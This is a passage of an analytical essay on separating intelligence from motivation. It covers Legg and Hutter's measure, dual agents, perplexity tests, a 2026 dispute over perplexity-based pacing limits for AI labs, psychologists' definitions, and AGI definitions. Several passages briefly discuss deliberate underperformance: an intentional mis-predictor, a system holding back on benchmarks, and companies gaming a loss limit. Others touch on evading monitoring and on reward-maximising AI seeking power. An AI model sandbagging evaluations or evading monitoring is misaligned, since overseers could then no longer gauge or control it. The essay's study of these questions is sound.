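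The absolute value repairs the contrary agent's score. AIXI's twin sister now scores as high as AIXI, and in the coin game the dual gets 0.8, the same as the reward-seeker. But a dual may sometimes not deserve its high score. Alexander and Hutter describe the dual as acting as the original agent would if it confused punishments with rewards, which sounds like a mistake. Alexander and colleagues describe it as acting as the original would if it wanted punishments, which is a matter of motivation. Both descriptions fit the same formula. An agent that wants reward but consistently misreads the sign would behave just like one that wants punishment, and the absolute value would give both the same high score.

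### Finding the sign

An agent with a negative score could still be useful. Anyone who knew this could flip the sign of its rewards and get the same benefit as from its dual. But Alexander and Hutter show that, for some symmetric reference machines, no program can work out the sign of every agent's score, even if it is allowed to give a wrong answer, or never answer, for agents whose score is exactly 0.

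Their example is a machine on which one environment and its dual outweigh all the others. The environment first gives the agent a reward of 0.01, then waits for it to enter the code of a computer program. If it does, the environment gives it a reward of -0.51 and runs the program. If the program ever stops, the agent gets a further reward of 1. Its total reward is therefore +0.50 if the program stops and -0.50 if it runs forever.

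Suppose an agent enters one particular program if its first reward is +0.01 and does nothing if its first reward is -0.01. It gets -0.01 in the dual environment, so its combined total is +0.49 if the program stops and -0.51 if it doesn't. Working out the sign of the agent's score would therefore show whether the program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program.

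Alexander and Hutter leave open whether the sign is computable for any symmetric machine. It is easy to compute on some asymmetric machines. For instance, if a very simple environment gives every agent +1 and outweighs all the others combined, every score is positive. The proof rules out a method that works for every agent, but in practice a tester could run an ordinary agent in many sampled environments and see whether its average was clearly below zero.

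### Indifference and other goals

Taking the absolute value doesn't change the indifferent agent's score of 0, so the player that always says heads still scores the same as the random guesser. It also doesn't help an agent that tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to seek reward or punishment. In the coin game this agent averages either +0.8 or -0.8 in any one interaction, so it always shows that it has understood the game. But its expected score is 0, because the measure averages the results before dropping the sign. Socrates would say that Hippias has the power to lie about sums whether or not he uses it, but under the absolute value an agent gets credit only if it consistently seeks one extreme.

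An agent pursuing some other goal can have the same problem. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, discuss Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which explore because they intrinsically desire surprise. Suppose such an agent seeks surprise only in its observations and ignores reward. It might explore cleverly and learn a great deal about its surroundings, but it would be its own dual and would score 0 on both measures.

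Wyeth and Hutter generalise AIXI to pursue goals other than reward. They replace total reward with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible history according to how desirable it is. They do this partly out of concern that an AIXI that maximises reward might seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose to give it. They do not propose a new intelligence score, but their framework suggests scoring each agent by how well it does on its own utility function. Under that score, the knowledge-seeker would get credit for what it learned.

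Deciding which utility function belongs to which agent would be difficult. Behaviour alone isn't enough to identify it, because any predictable behaviour fits some utility function perfectly. For example, an algorithm that prints the digits of $\sqrt{e}$ would get the highest possible score under a utility function that adds a little for every correct digit. Using the absolute value avoids this problem because it allows only two goals, getting reward and getting punishment, and the agent gets credit for whichever it achieves.

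## Can intelligence be measured by prediction alone?

A tester who can't tell what an agent wants could ask every agent to predict what comes next in a sequence. A predictor has no rewards to collect and cannot influence what it predicts. It reads part of the sequence and assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and the tester compares these probabilities with what actually follows. This is probably as close as anyone has got to measuring understanding without a goal. Human tests can involve prediction too. Legg and Hutter point out that the right answer in Raven's matrices is the one predicted by the simplest pattern that fits.

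### Probabilities, bits and perplexity

Suppose a model reads a text word by word and, before each new word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. The next four words turn out to be ones to which it had given probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Multiplied together, these give the whole phrase a probability of 0.01. A model that was choosing blindly among $N$ equally likely words each time would have given the phrase a probability of $1/N^4$, which is 0.01 when $N$ is about 3.16. This number is the model's perplexity on the phrase:

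$$(0.5 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 \times 0.1)^{-1/4} = 100^{1/4} \approx 3.16$$

On average, then, the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely words. A predictor that always gave the correct word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is about 1.15 here. They also usually count in tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.

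The same probabilities determine how small a computer can make the text. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, showed in 1948 that the best code uses about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for an item of probability $p$, so likely items get short codes. The four words above need 1, 2, 0.32 and 3.32 bits, or 6.64 in total. Arithmetic coding gets very close to such totals on a long file. To unpack the file, the computer runs the same model to get the same probabilities, then uses the stored bits to work out each word. A better predictor therefore makes a smaller file. Conversely, a compressor that gives some texts shorter codes than others in effect assigns them higher probabilities.

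### Letters, Wikipedia and evaders

José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, from the late 1990s, consists of letter sequences like this one:

a, a, z, c, y, e, x, _

The answer is g. The sequence interleaves two simpler ones: a, z, y, x, which runs backwards through the alphabet, and a, c, e, g, which moves forwards two letters at a time. Hernández-Orallo calculated the difficulty of this IQ-style question instead of finding it by trial on students. He used a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that counts a program's running time as well as its length. Unlike the original, the variant is computable, because a search can stop programs that run too long. The item above has a complexity of 12, while a, d, g, j, _ has a complexity of 9. When people took the test, they got fewer items right as the complexity rose, and their scores correlated with their results on a conventional intelligence test.

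Specialised programs can solve such narrow puzzles. In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of under a thousand lines that got roughly average human scores on several IQ tests, but nobody would call it as intelligent as an average human.

Ordinary text is much harder to predict with a few tricks. In 1999, Matt Mahoney proposed text compression as a test of AI. Shannon had estimated, by having people guess letters, that English carries roughly one bit of information per character. Mahoney argued that a machine that predicted text as well as people do would need much of their knowledge. Someone guessing the next word of a detective story, for example, will do better if they know grammar, some law and how people behave when they lie.

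Hutter turned this idea into a contest in 2006. Since 2020, entrants in the Hutter Prize have had to compress a billion bytes of English Wikipedia. The size of the unpacking program counts towards the total, so entrants gain nothing by storing the text inside the program. By September 2024 the record was about 111 million bytes, or 0.89 bits per byte. The rule about the program also makes a large language model useless here, because the model would take up more space than the text. A program has to learn nearly everything from the file, so the prize measures how well it learns from a fixed amount of text, whereas the perplexity of a finished language model mostly reflects what it learned beforehand.

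Bill Hibbard's 2011 measure tests a predictor against an opponent called an evader. In each round, both choose 0 or 1. The predictor wins if the choices match, and the evader wins if they differ. Hibbard sorted evaders into levels by how much computing time they may use. Evaders with more time are harder to beat because, given enough of it, an evader can simulate a particular predictor and do the opposite. A predictor passes a level if it eventually stops making mistakes against every evader in it. Its intelligence is the highest level it passes, whereas Legg and Hutter's score depends mostly on simple environments.

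### The insightful spectator

Legg and Hutter discuss the C-Test and text compression in their survey of machine intelligence tests. They accept that prediction matters a great deal, but object that success in the world requires more than being an "insightful spectator". An agent must also choose what to do, and its choices affect what happens next.

A defender of prediction can answer that if a system can predict what would follow from each possible action, a short extra rule will turn it into an agent. The rule is to take the action with the best predicted total reward. Hutter's AIXI works this way, with an ideal predictor at its core. On this view, a pure predictor lacks only a goal, and a measure that ignores goals shouldn't give it a lower score for that.

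But the extra rule is easier to state than to follow. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can predict the board after any move. Finding a winning move is much harder because it requires searching through an enormous number of continuations and knowing which ones to ignore. A perfect predictor of chess positions may be unable to do this, and giving it the goal of winning wouldn't help. A system that only predicts also can't run experiments. It has to learn from whatever it happens to see, while an agent can press the other button to find out what it does.

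Legg and Hutter's objection is therefore partly about competence and doesn't depend on their view of goals. Ngo could accept it too, since understanding how to perform a task often includes planning. Some later writers divide intelligence into prediction and steering, and a test of prediction leaves out both the skill of steering and the wish to steer.

### Predicting badly on purpose

Prediction tests don't fully separate intelligence from motivation either. Alexander and Hutter remark in passing, at the end of their paper on punishments, that "an intentional mis-predictor underperforms a 0-intelligence blind guesser". This is easy to check with the coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

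Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. A forecaster who knows this and gives heads a probability of 0.9 has an average log loss of 0.47 bits per toss, the lowest possible because the coin is random. A forecaster who knows nothing about the coin and gives each side 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit. A forecaster who knows the bias but wants to fail might give heads a probability of 0.1, for a loss of about 3 bits. That is a perplexity of about 8, compared with 2 for the uninformed forecaster. The forecaster who wants to fail knows as much as the first one but scores far worse than the one who knows nothing.

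Hibbard's scale has no scores below zero, so it doesn't distinguish a skilful mis-predictor from a blind guesser. Both fail the lowest level, even though the guesser wins about half the rounds and the mis-predictor wins hardly any.

As with dual agents, the contrary forecasts become useful once someone reverses them. A bored forecaster who knows how the coin behaves but says 50-50 every time is harder to detect, because the loss is 1 bit per toss, the same as the blind guesser's, and reversing a 50-50 forecast leaves it unchanged. A prediction test therefore replaces the many goals in Legg and Hutter's environments with the single goal of predicting well, but it still assumes that the forecaster has that goal.

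For some systems, it is safe to assume that the predictions a system gives are the best it can make. Pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, repeatedly adjusts the model to predict text better. Nothing in this process rewards making worse predictions than the model could, so its predictions should be close to its best. The assumption is less safe for a finished chatbot. A chatbot trained to be polite would probably give a low probability to the next insult in an angry comment thread, even if it could tell what was coming. Developers measure perplexity right after pretraining, which avoids this problem but leaves out everything the model learns later.

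### The yardstick dispute of 2026

Whether that omission matters became a practical question in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's perplexity figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that this one number describes most of what makes successive models more capable. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99. GPT-4 reached about 0.91 and could use written-out reasoning productively. OpenAI began producing groundbreaking answers to open problems in mathematics when it moved to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

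If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and that of the model that did the mathematics to a choice among 2.1. The numbers are low partly because the test text is OpenAI's own computer code, which is more repetitive than prose. The loss also can't fall to zero. Its minimum for the coin is 0.47 bits, but nobody knows the minimum for code or English. Pachocki expects that as models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in perplexity will mean larger leaps in intelligence.

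Pachocki wanted AI companies to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up this proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and proposed using it alongside other evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarised the plan as requiring safeguards before each step up.

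Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but saw three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. The first is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks such as coding and solving science problems. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with an in-house Anthropic score based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

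| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The loss hardly changed from GPT-4o to o3, while the score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with almost identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

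These are strong counterexamples to the idea that loss ranks models by capability, but Kaplan picked cases in which pretraining had barely changed. When pretraining changes a lot, lower loss can accompany greater capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

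OpenAI's own perplexity curve gives some support to both sides. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Mowshowitz also doubts how much the lower perplexity contributed to the mathematical breakthroughs, because nearly everything about the models was improving at once.

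### Comparing and cheating

Perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose a second model treats the four words from the earlier example as two longer tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.125 and 0.08. The phrase still has a probability of 0.01 and takes 6.64 bits to store, so the second model predicts it exactly as well as the first. But its perplexity is 10 instead of 3.16, because the same number of bits is averaged over two tokens instead of four.

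Microsoft's figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model is directly comparable with OpenAI's only because Microsoft used the same tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced the figure, suggested that other companies might have to report bits per byte, as the Hutter Prize in effect does. Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shape of its curve is comparable with OpenAI's (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

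The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a company could cheat. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could change its training to worsen a model's loss without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) made a similar point two days before Kaplan in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, using an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives Z a probability of zero, and a single Z in the test text makes the probability of the whole text zero.

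This is Alexander and Hutter's mis-predictor, except that the company, not the model, intends the failure. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would easily spot the missing Z. The auditors could read the training code and data, or briefly train the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Larsen and colleagues worry more about subtler cases, where it may be unclear what counts as cheating. For example, a company might have good reasons for training a model to predict several tokens at once, but this could worsen its perplexity on single tokens.

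### Is the missing part competence or motivation?

Pachocki and Kaplan agree that perplexity leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, but they describe those effects differently. According to the OpenAI essay, pretraining creates the intelligence, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning "elicit the latent capabilities" of the model. Kaplan writes that reinforcement learning teaches models how to do things. If Pachocki is right, perplexity measures most of a model's competence and misses mainly what leads the model to use it, but if Kaplan is right, it also misses a good part of the competence.

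Some of the training after pretraining clearly elicits knowledge the model already has. Given an exam question, a pretrained model may well continue with another question, because exam papers list one question after another, even though it may know the answer. A little more training is enough to make it answer, and in a loose sense this gives the model a motive. The training changes what the model does with its knowledge much more than it changes the knowledge.

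The jump from GPT-4o to o3 is harder to explain in this way. The o-series models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and Pachocki concedes that such reasoning makes models drastically more capable without reducing their perplexity. Many people can multiply 47 by 86 on paper but not in their heads. Measuring perplexity is like testing them without paper, because the model has to predict each token without first writing out its reasoning. Pachocki could say that the ability was already there, because GPT-4 could reason productively in writing before OpenAI trained models to do it. But a model that practises on thousands of problems, and is rewarded when it solves them, can also learn which approaches work and when to check a step. This is a gain in competence, because the model is learning how to do the task.

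One could test how much of the gain is new by giving the pretrained model the same problems with every helpful prompt anyone can think of. Any problems it then solved would support Pachocki's view, and any it never came close to solving would support Kaplan's. The table can't be used to settle this, because the capability score measures performance, which rises whether a model learns something new or starts using what it already had.

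Perplexity doesn't measure motivation in the ordinary sense of what a model is inclined to do. A developer could train one copy of a pretrained model to be honest and another to deceive, and both would have the same pretraining loss. Kaplan's third drawback depends on this. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models departing from what people intend. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

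Kaplan would therefore track several other things alongside loss, including what models can do after all their training and how well they can evade monitoring. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on perplexity, because they see what it misses as a reason to add further limits rather than reject this one. But they think it plausible that later training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, competence could rise a long way without any change in perplexity.

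## Does common usage keep intelligence apart from motivation?

Ngo's first reason for using "intelligence" in the narrower sense was that people already talk that way. For example, a teacher can call a child "bright but lazy" in a school report without contradiction, which wouldn't be possible if being bright included wanting to do the work.

"Hard-working but not very bright" is better evidence, because it separates intelligence from results. Suppose two pupils each get 70% in a maths exam. One revised every evening for a month, and the other didn't revise at all. Many teachers would call the second pupil brighter. They treat the mark as a clue to ability and adjust it for effort, which Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't do.

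Phrases like "bright but lazy" are only limited evidence that common usage keeps intelligence apart from motivation. "Tall but lazy" sounds odd because nobody expects tall people to work harder than short ones. "Bright but lazy" sounds natural partly because people expect a bright child to do well, and laziness disappoints that expectation. So people usually picture a bright person as achieving things, even if the word doesn't require it. The phrases also count only against Legg and Hutter's formula, not against their verbal definition, since a lazy child may well have the "ability to achieve goals".

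People also judge actions differently from the people who perform them. A doctor who smokes knows the risks better than most, and friends may call smoking a stupid thing for such a clever person to do. They call the habit stupid because of its effects, but still think the doctor is clever because of what she knows. People rarely need to separate intelligence from motivation when they talk about machines. They call a thermostat "smart" because it turns the heating down when the house is empty, and don't wonder whether more effort would improve its performance.

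### Goals in the collected definitions

Dictionaries are a more systematic record of usage than a handful of phrases. Legg and Hutter (2007) collected 71 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. The table shows how many explicitly mention a goal, purpose, end or objective.

| Who wrote the definition | Definitions | Mention a goal or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries and encyclopedias | 16 | 0 |
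| Groups of experts | 2 | 0 |
| Individual psychologists | 35 | 5 |
| AI researchers | 18 | 10 |

A looser count would give higher numbers, because many other definitions mention adapting to one's environment, which a person can do well or badly. Legg and Hutter collected definitions as they came across them over the years, so this isn't a random sample. Still, the gap between the groups is large, and it fits Linch's suggestion that people use something like Ngo's definition for humans and something like Legg and Hutter's for machines.

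The dictionaries mostly define intelligence as the ability to learn, understand or reason. Several add the ability to apply what one has learned, which is different from being inclined to apply it. None mentions effort or drive. This is probably the best support for Ngo's claim about common usage.

A definition can also mention goals without counting motivation as part of intelligence. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes physical strength and money. It less clearly excludes motivation, because the process that selects a machine's goals is also a computation.

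The psychologist Robert Sternberg defined "successful intelligence" as skill in achieving whatever one wants in life, whether that is good grades or a career in basketball. A person's wants set the goal against which the skill is measured, so the definition is hard to apply to someone who wants nothing. David Wechsler, who designed some of the most widely used intelligence tests, wrote of the ability to "act purposefully, think rationally, and deal effectively with the environment". Acting purposefully is closer to drive, and Wechsler did want drive to count as part of intelligence.

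Two other psychologists in the collection deal with effort directly, and they disagree. George Stoddard's definition includes keeping up difficult activities when they demand "a concentration of energy and a resistance to emotional forces". Cyril Burt defined intelligence as intellectual, not emotional or moral, and held that testers should try to rule out the effects of a child's "zeal, interest, industry". Burt's definition is the closest in the collection to Ngo's.

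### Lists of capacities

Some psychologists have defined intelligence without mentioning goals or success. Linda Gottfredson published a statement, signed by 52 experts, that calls intelligence "a very general mental capability" and gives examples such as reasoning, planning, thinking abstractly and learning quickly. Lewis Terman, who adapted the first modern intelligence test for American children, defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking.

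Legg and Hutter reply that their definition already covers such capacities, because anyone who lacked them would achieve fewer goals. Since they regard intelligence as the effect of these capacities, they don't have to list the ones an agent needs, and they can allow for machines that succeed by means humans don't have. They also object that Terman only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking. V. A. C. Henmon included the knowledge a person possesses in his definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter ask whether a library would then count as intelligent, and they require that an agent can use its knowledge effectively for some purpose.

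The reply explains why people value reasoning and planning, but it doesn't make the two kinds of definition equivalent, because capacities lead to success only in someone who uses them. The bored child who ticks boxes at random may have every capacity on Gottfredson's list and still show none of the effect. The point about the library doesn't help here either, because the child, unlike a library, could use what they know.

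Legg and Hutter's emphasis on success also depends on which definitions they started with. They began with ten that they thought took a similar perspective, found that success was a common theme, and interpreted other definitions in that light. If they had begun with the dictionaries and Gottfredson's statement, they might have decided that intelligence is the ability to learn and reason, and that success usually follows from it.

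Some definitions of intelligence judge success by a standard that doesn't depend on what the person wants. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, a 1921 symposium of fourteen leading investigators, Edward Thorndike defined intellect as "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact". But according to EBSCO, some other definitions from the symposium included non-intellectual qualities such as perseverance.

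### What people picture and what experts tick

Sternberg and several colleagues at Yale tried to find out what people without training in psychology meant by intelligence. As Sternberg (1980) reports in *People's Conceptions of Intelligence*, they asked people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains to list behaviours typical of intelligence or its absence. Experts and laypeople then rated the behaviours, and the two groups had quite similar ideas of what an intelligent person is like.

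In the team's 1981 study, laypeople's ratings fell into three clusters, which the researchers called practical problem-solving, verbal ability and social competence. The social cluster included admitting one's mistakes and showing an interest in the world at large, so laypeople's idea of intelligence covered more than competence at cognitive tasks.

Drive appears more clearly in a follow-up, Sternberg (1985), *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*. Thirty adults from New Haven rated how characteristic each of 156 behaviours was of an ideally intelligent person, on a nine-point scale. Forty Yale students then sorted the 40 top-rated behaviours into piles, grouping those likely to occur together in one person. One of the resulting groups was "goal orientation and attainment", which included seeking out information, knowing when to take an opportunity and being "motivated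 by goals".

This is evidence against Ngo's claim, but it is weaker than it looks because the adults were describing an ideal, which can include things that the word doesn't require. For example, someone describing the ideal grandmother may mention baking, though a grandmother doesn't have to bake. "Is motivated by goals" was also among the top behaviours for an ideally *creative* person, so people may simply see drive as a quality that admirable people tend to have.

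Sternberg would probably not accept the comparison with grandmothers. He follows Ulric Neisser, who thought that people call someone intelligent to the extent that the person resembles their idea of an intelligent person. If Neisser was right, people would see someone who lacks drive as at least a little less intelligent. Another of Sternberg's experiments suggests that this idea only partly overlaps with what intelligence tests measure. Thirty adults rated themselves on the same sort of behaviours, and how closely their answers matched the ideal correlated at 0.48 with their scores on a non-verbal intelligence test, which accounts for a little under a quarter of the variation in scores.

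Experts were much less willing to include motivation when asked about it directly. In September 1984, Snyderman and Rothman sent the questionnaire for their *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing* to 1,020 members of American scholarly organisations, mainly in psychology and education, and received 661 completed copies. For one question, respondents were given thirteen descriptions and ticked all those they considered important elements of intelligence.

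Of the experts who answered, 99.3% ticked abstract thinking or reasoning, 97.7% problem-solving ability and 96% the capacity to acquire knowledge. Only 24% ticked goal-directedness, about the same share as ticked sharp senses (24.4%), and only 18.9% ticked achievement motivation.

The same experts did think that motivation affects test scores. Snyderman and Rothman asked them to rate how important six personal characteristics were to performance on intelligence tests, from 1 (little importance) to 4 (very important). Attentiveness averaged highest, at 3.39, followed by persistence at 2.96 and achievement motivation at 2.87. Most of these experts, then, thought that motivation influenced the score but was not part of what the tests were meant to measure. Ngo drew much the same distinction 36 years later.

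The survey gives less support for removing success from the definition. Just over 77% of the experts ticked adaptation to one's environment, which is close to what Legg and Hutter had in mind. Although the share was small, nearly one expert in five (18.9%) regarded achievement motivation as an important element of intelligence. Of that minority, 71.7% thought the usual tests didn't measure it adequately.

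### Wechsler's case for drive

Wechsler was the best-known defender of this minority view. According to the encyclopedia entry *Wechsler, David*, he thought that intelligence includes personality traits and emotional states as well as mental abilities, and that psychologists should measure all of them. He called these traits and states "non-intellective factors", which included drive and persistence.

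Wechsler started from the fact that people with the same test score can cope very differently with ordinary life; one may hold down a job while another keeps losing them. He reasoned that if intelligence is the capacity to deal effectively with one's environment, there is a case for counting whatever explains that difference as part of it. He also pointed out that intellectual abilities left much of the variation in test results unexplained, and attributed some of the remainder to drive and similar traits.

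Ngo could accept a weaker version of this view. *David Wechsler, PhD*, a short biography from Pearson, which publishes the Wechsler tests, describes him as believing that factors such as personality contribute to the *development* of intelligence. A persistent child reads more, learns more words and ends up more competent. Persistence then causes competence, much as practice makes someone good at the piano. A pianist who has lost all interest in practising can still play. Wechsler's view conflicts with the narrower definition only if persistence is part of intelligence itself.

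Pearson also says Wechsler viewed intelligence as "an effect rather than a cause". Legg and Hutter similarly call intelligence the effect of an agent's capacities. Both definitions include motivation because an effect depends on everything needed to produce it. But that makes it hard to decide what to exclude. Good health and a cheerful temperament also help people deal with their environment. Wechsler would have to explain why persistence belongs in intelligence and cheerfulness doesn't, or else accept both.

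His own tests covered much less than his theory. He put them together largely from older ones, including the Stanford-Binet and the US Army's tests for recruits. A later edition of his adult scale includes tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, short-term memory and assembling objects. An examiner may notice that someone gives up easily, but no part of the scale tests persistence.

Wechsler was trying to improve on common usage more than describe it. A psychology textbook from Macmillan adopts his definition, but notes that many people equate intelligence with "book smarts" and that his idea is much broader. A good reason can justify such a change. Chen takes four tests from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap for replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (it helps scientists state general laws), and simple. The similarity doesn't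 have to be close. For example, people once counted whales as fish, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept of fish because it was more useful to them.

Ngo's appeal to common usage addresses only the first of these tests. Wechsler could argue that a concept which includes drive is more fruitful because it better predicts how people will get on in life. But a psychologist can make the same predictions by measuring ability and persistence separately and using both scores. The psychologist can also tell from separate scores whether a struggling pupil needs help with the material or a reason to care about it, which a combined score would not show.

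Carnap also noticed that writers on probability were arguing past each other because some used the word to mean how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and others used it to mean how often something happens in the long run. The psychologist Hans Eysenck similarly gave three senses of "intelligence" separate labels. Intelligence A is the biological basis of mental ability. Intelligence B is how A shows itself in everyday life, together with everything that influences its expression. Intelligence C is performance on tests.

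Motivation is part of Intelligence B and can affect Intelligence C, but it is not part of Intelligence A. Ngo's "ability to understand" isn't quite any of the three, because much of what a person understands is learned rather than biological. Still, given these labels, part of the dispute between Ngo and Wechsler looks like a disagreement about which sense should be called simply "intelligence".

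### Doing one's best

Lee Cronbach, who wrote a standard textbook on psychological testing, distinguished tests of maximum performance from tests of typical performance. A typing test shows how fast an applicant can type when a job depends on it, while watching the same person at work shows how fast they usually type. Cronbach classed intelligence tests as tests of maximum performance, and questionnaires about personality and interests as tests of typical performance.

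This is still how most people think of intelligence tests. Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues (2011) begin *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* by noting that the tests are widely assumed to measure maximal intellectual performance. On this assumption, everyone tries as hard as they can, so differences in scores reflect competence rather than motivation. Experiments, such as those that pay for correct answers, can test whether people do try their hardest.

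Legg and Hutter's formula is closer to a measure of typical performance. A tester who followed Cronbach would say the bored child's session failed to measure the child's intelligence, but under the formula the session would count like any other.

Edwin Boring said in 1923 that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. If some people don't try, the tests partly measure willingness to try, and Boring's definition counts that willingness as part of intelligence. It also leaves no way to say that a test result was misleading because the person didn't make an effort. Sternberg and Kaufman, in *Human abilities*, call the definition empty and circular.

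Typical performance also has defenders. In the 1990s the psychologist Phillip Ackerman argued that researchers had concentrated too much on what people can do in a short test. How much an adult knows depends on years of reading and thinking, which some people habitually do more than others. This is a good reason to measure intellectual habits, but, as with the weaker reading of Wechsler, we can treat those habits as a cause of competence and name them separately.

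Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai made maximal performance part of the definition in *Defining intelligence* (2024). They define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully using perceptual and cognitive abilities. They define artificial intelligence the same way, but with computational algorithms in place of perception and cognition. The word "novel" rules out memorised answers.

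This definition includes goals but not motivation, so a definition can have one without the other. The goal determines what counts as success, and "maximal" means that the score should reflect the best a person or system could do. The definition is close to what Legg and Hutter's original sentence means in ordinary English, but it is harder to apply than their formula because a person may never perform at their best.

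### What definitions of AGI count

Much of the recent argument in AI is about how to define AGI rather than intelligence in general. In *Levels of AGI*, Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and other colleagues at Google DeepMind rate systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with skilled adults, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do. A chess engine can outperform every human, but only on a tiny fraction of cognitive tasks. The *Intelligence* chapter of CeSIA's AI safety textbook explains the scheme at some length.

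The scheme treats autonomy as a variable separate from performance. At a low level of autonomy, a person controls the whole task and uses the AI for the dull parts. At a higher level, the AI takes on a substantial share of the work. This differs from Ngo's separation of competence from motivation because autonomy is about how much of a job people leave to the system. Someone could hand an entire project to a system that put little effort into it, and a system that answered one question at a time might do its best on each.

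*Levels of AGI* doesn't officially count motivation. It requires that a system can perform the relevant tasks, not that anyone has deployed it to do them, which resembles Shah's "could". In practice, though, researchers measure performance with benchmarks, so a system that held back on them would receive a lower level than its competence deserved.

OpenAI's definition is more demanding. It describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". On the natural reading, a system would not qualify if it knew how to do all this work but wouldn't do it. The definition therefore requires autonomy and also motivation, at least in the sense that something has to get the system to do the work.

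Legg's more recent term "minimal AGI" refers to an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. "Typically" here refers to what most people are capable of, not to Cronbach's typical performance. Motivation doesn't count because the agent only has to be *able* to do these things. Legg still uses the older definition in *From AGI to ASI*.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, returns to a list of capacities. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, the researchers use a theory of human abilities that underlies many modern intelligence tests, and divide cognition into ten equally weighted areas, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, working memory and speed. None of the ten is drive or persistence, so motivation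 doesn't count here either. Motivation can still affect the result, because the researchers have to estimate each ability from a system's test performance.

For most purposes, CeSIA prefers to avoid the word "intelligence" and ask about capabilities, meaning what a system can do. It cites the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, who recommends the same because people disagree about what intelligence is or connect it with consciousness. CeSIA also mentions a separate variable for a model's propensities, or what it tends to do by default. Propensities are broader than motivation, since a model may write long answers out of habit, with no aim. But researchers can use the two terms to separate ability from inclination without first agreeing on what "intelligence" means.

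## What is it to be able to do a task without trying to do it?

To separate ability from inclination, we need an account of what it is to have an ability and not use it. Ngo's phrase "the ability to understand how to perform a task" doesn't provide one, because it conflates knowing how to do something with being able to do it. A pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play. She can hear that a pupil has used the wrong finger and explain which one to use, but she can't play. A sleeping pianist with healthy hands knows how to play and, in the ordinary sense, can play, but isn't playing.

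Competence is knowing how to do a task, so the pianist with injured arms is still competent at playing. Legg and Hutter would reach much the same conclusion, because they count her arms as part of the environment.

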